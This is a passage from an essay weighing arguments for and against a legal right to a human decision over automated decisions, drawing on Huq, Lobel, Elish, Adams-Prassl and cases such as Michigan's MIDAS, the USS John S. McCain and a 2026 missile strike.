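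Approving a system also cannot correct an error in a particular file. A council might examine a lending or benefits algorithm thoroughly, find it accurate and fair, and approve it, but the woman with the repaid debt would still be refused and would need someone to look at her proof of payment.

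## Arguments for and against a right to a human decision

If the aim is only to correct the record of the woman with the repaid debt, software can do that and score her again without a person. A right to a human decision has to rest on one of the three usual reasons: respect for the person, accuracy or responsibility. These reasons require different rules, and a rule that serves one may do nothing for the others.

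### Judgement by another person

Crootof and colleagues distinguish weak and strong versions of the argument from dignity. In the weak version, a human decision-maker matters because of what they do for the applicant, such as listening to her or adjusting a general rule to her circumstances. Suppose software estimates the risk of an operation on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness will disregard the estimate. This is a good reason to involve the doctor, but it no longer applies once someone adds a question about transfusions to the software.

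On the strong version, judgement by a person is more humane in itself, even if the result is the same. Defending this view requires explaining what a person has that software lacks. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser 2019) mentions one explanation, from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that equality requires the people who judge and the people they judge to be able, in principle, to change places. A judge may one day stand trial and a loan officer may need a loan, but software can't be in either position. Better software doesn't weaken this argument, because it isn't about the quality of the decisions. It supports a ban on solely automated decisions, since a person would have to decide every serious case, whether or not anyone complained.

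Huq doubts that human decisions are usually more dignified. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may judge someone in a few minutes, take a dislike to them, and discuss their failings in front of strangers. Users of the therapy chatbot Woebot reported that it was easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Huq suggests that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might prefer software for the same reason. Huq also suggests that wanting a human to decide may be a habit that the next generation won't share.

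Huq is probably right about many offices, but these points are about people's preferences, which differ. A man who is ashamed of his debts may be glad that nobody asks about them, while a woman who fell behind when her husband was ill may badly want to explain. This is a reason to let each of them choose. It is also a reason not to be satisfied with an employee who approves refusals in a back office without meeting or hearing from the applicant, even if that may be enough to satisfy Article 22. If the purpose of having a human is to listen, the law should provide review on request, with a chance to speak to the reviewer.

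Huq argues that mercy can't be the basis of a right, because by definition nobody is entitled to it. But a prisoner who has no right to a pardon can still petition somebody with the power to grant one. The bank's customer could likewise have a right to ask for an exception without having a right to get it. She would need a reviewer who is allowed to depart from the bank's criteria, and few of the rules in force require one.

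In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, the political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat is more worried about society than about the individual applicant. Bhorat argues that people become good citizens partly through practice in making decisions, and that automation takes this practice away. This is a decent argument for keeping juries and town councils, but a much weaker one for requiring human decisions on loans, because an applicant gets no practice in deliberation when an employee she never meets turns her down.

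Some lawyers think the right is becoming part of international law. Shany argued in *From digital rights to international human rights* (December 2023) that it was well on its way to recognition as a universal human right. Such a right belongs to everyone regardless of status or conduct, and states must protect it, including against companies. Shany found versions of the right to a human decision outside Europe. China's 2021 data protection law lets people reject a solely automated decision that significantly affects them, and an African Union convention with a similar right took effect in June 2023 with 15 member states. The moral concerns behind these laws, such as arbitrary power and the lack of any chance to take part, resemble those behind older rights to due process and equality.

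Shany acknowledged that one element was missing, because lawmakers rarely claimed that the right had broad political support worldwide, but expected this to change as more countries adopted it. Since then, Britain has dropped its general ban and the European Commission has proposed loosening the original EU ban, so the trend is less clear than it was in 2023. The laws also differ over whether the right is a ban, a way to opt out, or an appeal. The woman with the stale debt would get such different protections under each that it is a stretch to say the world is converging on one right.

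### Huq's "well-calibrated machine decision"

Huq's broader argument concerns governments that use machine learning to grant benefits or impose burdens such as detention. Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and finds none of them sufficient: accuracy across the whole population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual decisions, and effects on society at large. People already choose the data and design the software, so the right is meaningful only if a person acts after the software has classified someone. Any argument for the right therefore has to support adding this later step.

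An example that Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil seems to support a right to a human decision. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check that had flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it.

Huq accepts that the official helped Taylor but objects to building a general rule on her story, because officials who review every result may add more errors than they remove. Huq borrows the term "undue process" for safeguards that do more harm than good. In 2005, for instance, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, a simple algorithm written on paper. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

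Sentences that vary more are not necessarily less just, since guidelines can treat everyone alike and still be too harsh. Huq considers whether judges were fitting sentences to individual offenders, but doubts it. The example is also a poor match for Taylor's situation because judges got discretion over every sentence, whereas a reviewer who acts only on request sees only the files of people who object, often with new evidence. Huq also worries that if only refusals are reviewed, the new errors will all run in one direction. For housing assistance, though, a legislature might reasonably accept a few wrongful grants rather than leave a family on the street.

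Huq is more persuasive about two other common complaints. The first is that software judges people by statistics about others, but officials often do the same, as when a loan officer is wary of young men. The second is that automation shifts power towards governments and large companies. An individual right is a weak remedy for this because scattered people would have to use it often enough to have an effect, and many of them depend on the organisation they would have to challenge.

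Huq would replace the right to a human with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves most of the detail to later work.

Equality shows how much there is to settle. Huq notes that the common measures of false alarms cannot all be equal across groups. Suppose that a tool labels defendants as high risk. In group A, 50 of 100 people would reoffend, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. The tool catches 80 per cent of the future offenders in each group, and 80 per cent of its labels are right in each group. It therefore labels 50 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 people in group B, 4 of them wrongly. But group A has only 50 harmless people and group B has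 80, so the tool wrongly labels 20 per cent of the harmless people in A and only 5 per cent of those in B. In general, if *p* is the share of the group who would reoffend, *c* the share of those whom the tool catches, and *v* the share of its labels that are right, the share of harmless people with a wrong label is

*c* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*.

If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the groups' false alarm rates must differ unless the tool's labels are always right. Huq points out that giving the decision to people doesn't remove the problem, because their errors can be just as uneven and may be more frequent. Still, somebody has to choose which measure to equalise, and the software's accuracy doesn't determine that choice.

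A defendant also can't tell from one label whether the tool is well calibrated. Checking calibration takes records of thousands of cases, so Huq's right would depend on monitoring by regulators or on lawsuits by plaintiffs who can get the data. A well-calibrated tool can still be wrong about Catherine Taylor, so she would also need some way to correct her record, though not necessarily a human decision.

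Huq argues that software should not decide where there is no good measure of what the state wants to predict, such as a teacher's quality, or where the decision involves a moral judgement. These exceptions cover many cases, including most trials. Huq wrote in 2020 that machines would not be able to make moral decisions in the foreseeable future. Language models can now read a plea for leniency and answer it with reasons, so the exception for moral judgement now depends less on what software can do and more on who ought to have the authority to decide.

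### Accuracy, and when to take people out

Michigan's unemployment agency had a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large, and the state later agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. But a 44 per cent error rate is still terrible, which suggests that the agency needed a better system more than it needed more reviewers.

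In *Automation Rights*, the law professor Orly Lobel (2024) argues that lawmakers have the relationship between risk and human involvement backwards, because they are more likely to require a human when the stakes are higher, even where automation is safer. Hundreds of bills and official documents restrict AI, but almost none requires it. Lobel proposes a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, where it outperforms people. To identify those cases, Lobel says, lawmakers should compare software with existing human practice on six points: results, scale and access, opacity, how easily anyone can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. Lobel argues that people debating automation in public usually consider only software's failures and forget how badly humans do the same job.

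Aviation already has a rule of this kind. Aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Lobel also defends Governor Newsom's vetoes, in 2023 and 2024, of bills that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. Clearing criminal records is an example closer to loans and benefits. Many Americans with old convictions have a legal right to clear their records but never do, because they would have to apply. Lobel cites Colleen Chien's proposal that the state should find these people and clear their records automatically. Having an official approve each case seems to benefit no one.

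The autopilot rule works because anyone can measure whether a plane is at the right altitude, but there is no such check on a refused loan or a rejected job application. It can therefore be unclear whether software outperforms people, and a duty to automate would depend on whose measure of performance the legislature adopted. Lobel's proposal is strongest for decisions such as clearing records, which avoids most of this difficulty because the criteria are fixed and the decision helps the person. When a refusal depends on disputed facts, the applicant may still need a person to establish them.

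Automation changes the job of the person who works with it, which is a problem for the obvious compromise of letting software and people each do what they are good at. Someone who used to decide cases now watches for rare mistakes, which people do badly, and gradually loses the skill of deciding. A lawmaker may notice that an algorithm handles unusual cases badly, add a person who handles them well, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists engineers once drew up of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

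An automated system can become more dangerous when people are given more control over it than it was designed for. This happened on the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain*. Its new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain had the crew use it in manual mode. The captain didn't know that this switched off several safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations by accident. In August 2017 they did so without noticing, partly because the display used tiny letters to show which station was steering. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died.

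Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say what the human is for and then to regulate the whole arrangement of software, staff and organisation. Their nine roles look like this for a loan:

| Role | What the person does | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catches the outdated debt, or a pattern of bias | Information the software lacks, and results for many applicants |
| Resilience | Takes over when the software fails | A stop switch, and practice in deciding without the software |
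| Justification | Explains the refusal | The actual reasons for it |
| Dignity | Hears the applicant | A conversation, and time for it |
| Accountability | Answers for the refusal | Authority over the decision |
| Stand-in | Shows that the bank has done something | Nothing beyond being there |
| Friction | Slows down refusals | A limit on cases per day |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | A salary |
| Interface | Helps the applicant deal with the system | Patience and a telephone |

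One employee can fill several of these roles, but not always well. Slowing decisions down is useful when a bank is about to refuse thousands of people because of a faulty data feed, but it frustrates an applicant who needs a quick answer about a new document. A vague rule also lets the bank choose the cheapest role, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are now stand-ins.

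The design that best improves accuracy depends on who has useful information and what kind of errors occur. Prior approval makes sense where reviewers have good information of their own, and review on request makes sense where the applicant does. Monitoring suits errors that show up only across many cases. If human review makes the results worse in tests, accuracy is a reason for the legislature to remove it, and anyone who wants to keep it has to rely on one of the other reasons.

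### Who answers for the decision

Unlike a computer program, a person can explain a decision under questioning, feel ashamed of it and lose a job over it. This difference was part of the European Commission's concern in 1992 about officials who defer to software. Someone who has to sign a refusal may also think harder about it. Crootof and colleagues agree that holding a reviewer responsible can be fair if that person had the power, information, judgement and time to decide. One example is a doctor who considers a program's suggestion and then chooses the treatment.

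A bank is legally responsible for a refusal whether an employee or a program produced it, and a court can fine the bank in either case, so the need for accountability doesn't show that every decision needs its own human. A human in the loop adds an individual to blame, who may not be the person at fault.

Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. This can happen without anyone planning it, simply because journalists and investigators start with the last person who touched the controls.

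Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. For weeks the plant's managers had also put off fixing the clogged filters that started the trouble. Within two weeks a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators did make serious mistakes, but the control room's designers and the managers who postponed the repairs had more power to prevent those mistakes.

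The Navy dealt with the *McCain* in much the same way. It charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the navigation system on other destroyers. According to the investigation that Crootof and colleagues cite, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system is known to have faced consequences.

Weapons fall under other bodies of law, but a missile strike in 2026 severely tests the idea that human approval secures responsibility. On 28 February, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. The military used Palantir's Maven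 software to process intelligence and help plan strikes, but the admiral in charge said that humans kept the final authority over targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting establishes that the software decided on its own. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that senior commanders approved some strikes despite warnings that the target records were out of date. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the public does not know who approved this target, what they saw or how long they had. Officials described the strike as the result of many small decisions, which would let each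 person involved blame someone else. If CNN's sources are right, however, commanders with real power to stop made some of those decisions, and Elish's concept does not excuse them. By late September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

Human approval identifies a person to question first, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will answer. If responsibility is the reason for a rule, the duty should fall on whoever controls the conditions of the decision. At a bank, those are the executives who buy the software, set the targets and decide how many files each employee handles. They should have to keep records and prove that employees actually reviewed the decisions, as the GDPR's accountability principle already suggests. An employee's signature is useful evidence about that employee, but a poor substitute for those records.

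Several American states are considering bills that would put workers in the loop. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* applies Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone to these bills and asks whether workers have the necessary training, what pressure they face to accept the software's recommendation, and whether they have a right to reject it. A bill would create a moral crumple zone if it made a nurse responsible for an algorithm's advice but let the hospital discipline her for departing from it.

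### Real and apparent humans

The person affected by the decision may not be able to tell any of this. *Strange Loops* therefore classifies decisions by whether a human can really influence them and whether one seems to, which gives four combinations.

| | A human can influence the decision | No human can |
|---|---|---|
| **A human seems to be involved** | "Manifest humanity": a judge hears a case | "Skeuomorphic humanity": a clerk reads out a result that they can't change |
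| **No human seems to be involved** | "Faux automation": hidden workers do what the software seems to do | "Full automation": an openly computerised lottery |

A skeuomorph is a design feature left over from an older object, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues apply the word to people who remain in a process as decoration. Their example is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who says that insurance cards must be on paper, with no exceptions. The motorist sees a human face and starts to plead, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception. A clerk without discretion is decorative whether or not a computer is involved.

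Nominal human review usually makes an automated decision harder to contest. If a bank's refusal carries a manager's name, an applicant with a stale debt may think that somebody has weighed her case and that arguing is pointless. Or she may spend a week trying to persuade an employee who can't change the score. Nominal review also harms the public, because voters who believe that officials still decide will not ask whether they want the decision automated.

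Faux automation, in which people do work that appears to be automated, misleads in the opposite direction. In 2019 Google admitted that about a quarter of the calls placed through Duplex, its automated telephone assistant, began with a human caller. When hidden moderators remove posts from a social network, users may blame an algorithm when the problem is the moderators' instructions or working conditions. The workers suffer too, because users who don't know about them are unlikely to worry about their pay.

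Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think it is sometimes acceptable to involve a person who has no power over the outcome. A dying patient may want to hear the prognosis from a doctor, even if software produced it and the doctor can't change it. But that is a reason for a person to deliver the news, and it has no bearing on who should decide. A bank could do the same without deception by having an employee call the applicant, explain that software had refused her, and tell her who can reconsider. A right to be told what the human in the loop did, which Europeans still lack, would cost little and would make nominal review harder to hide.

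### Before, after and above the decision

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford labour lawyer, opposes relying on a general right to a human decision. In the outline *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) argues that one rule for consumer credit, health care, public services and employment is bound to be too vague to apply consistently, too detailed to suit every setting, or both. He attributes this problem to a misunderstanding of the engineering research, which in his view does not support a blanket ban and shows that human intervention sometimes makes things worse. In a 2026 abstract, *The Right to a Human Decision*, he reviews the reasons for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts".

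The alternative is to protect human agency, meaning people's ability to shape and contest automated decisions, at several points:

- *Before* the loop, the people whom a system will affect help to decide whether and how an organisation uses it. At work, this means rights to information and consultation.
- *After* the loop, a person can challenge an individual decision and get a meaningful review.
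- *Above* the loop, the organisation regularly assesses the effects of the whole system.

Adams-Prassl would still ban full automation for a few decisions, such as dismissing a worker. The EU's Platform Work Directive adopted several parts of a blueprint that Adams-Prassl and colleagues published in 2023.

Protections at several stages serve the three reasons for a right to a human decision better than a general ban on automated decisions does. Review after a decision gives people a hearing, assessing the whole system can improve accuracy, and consultation beforehand makes managers defend their choices while they can still change them. Uber's drivers might have benefited more from a say in the fraud rules than from having a second employee in Kraków review their cases.

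But "failed on all counts" seems too harsh, because three of those drivers won in the Amsterdam appeal court thanks to Article 22. A general rule also covers uses that nobody foresaw when drafting specific ones. Article 22 applied to ride-hailing apps years before the EU wrote a rule for platforms.

Consulting affected people before a system is used is also much easier to arrange at work than elsewhere. Employees have unions and works councils that can read an impact assessment and bargain over it. Next year's loan applicants don't know each other, and many don't yet know they will apply. A regulator or consumer group would have to speak for them, and a bank has no obvious reason to consult either unless the law requires it.
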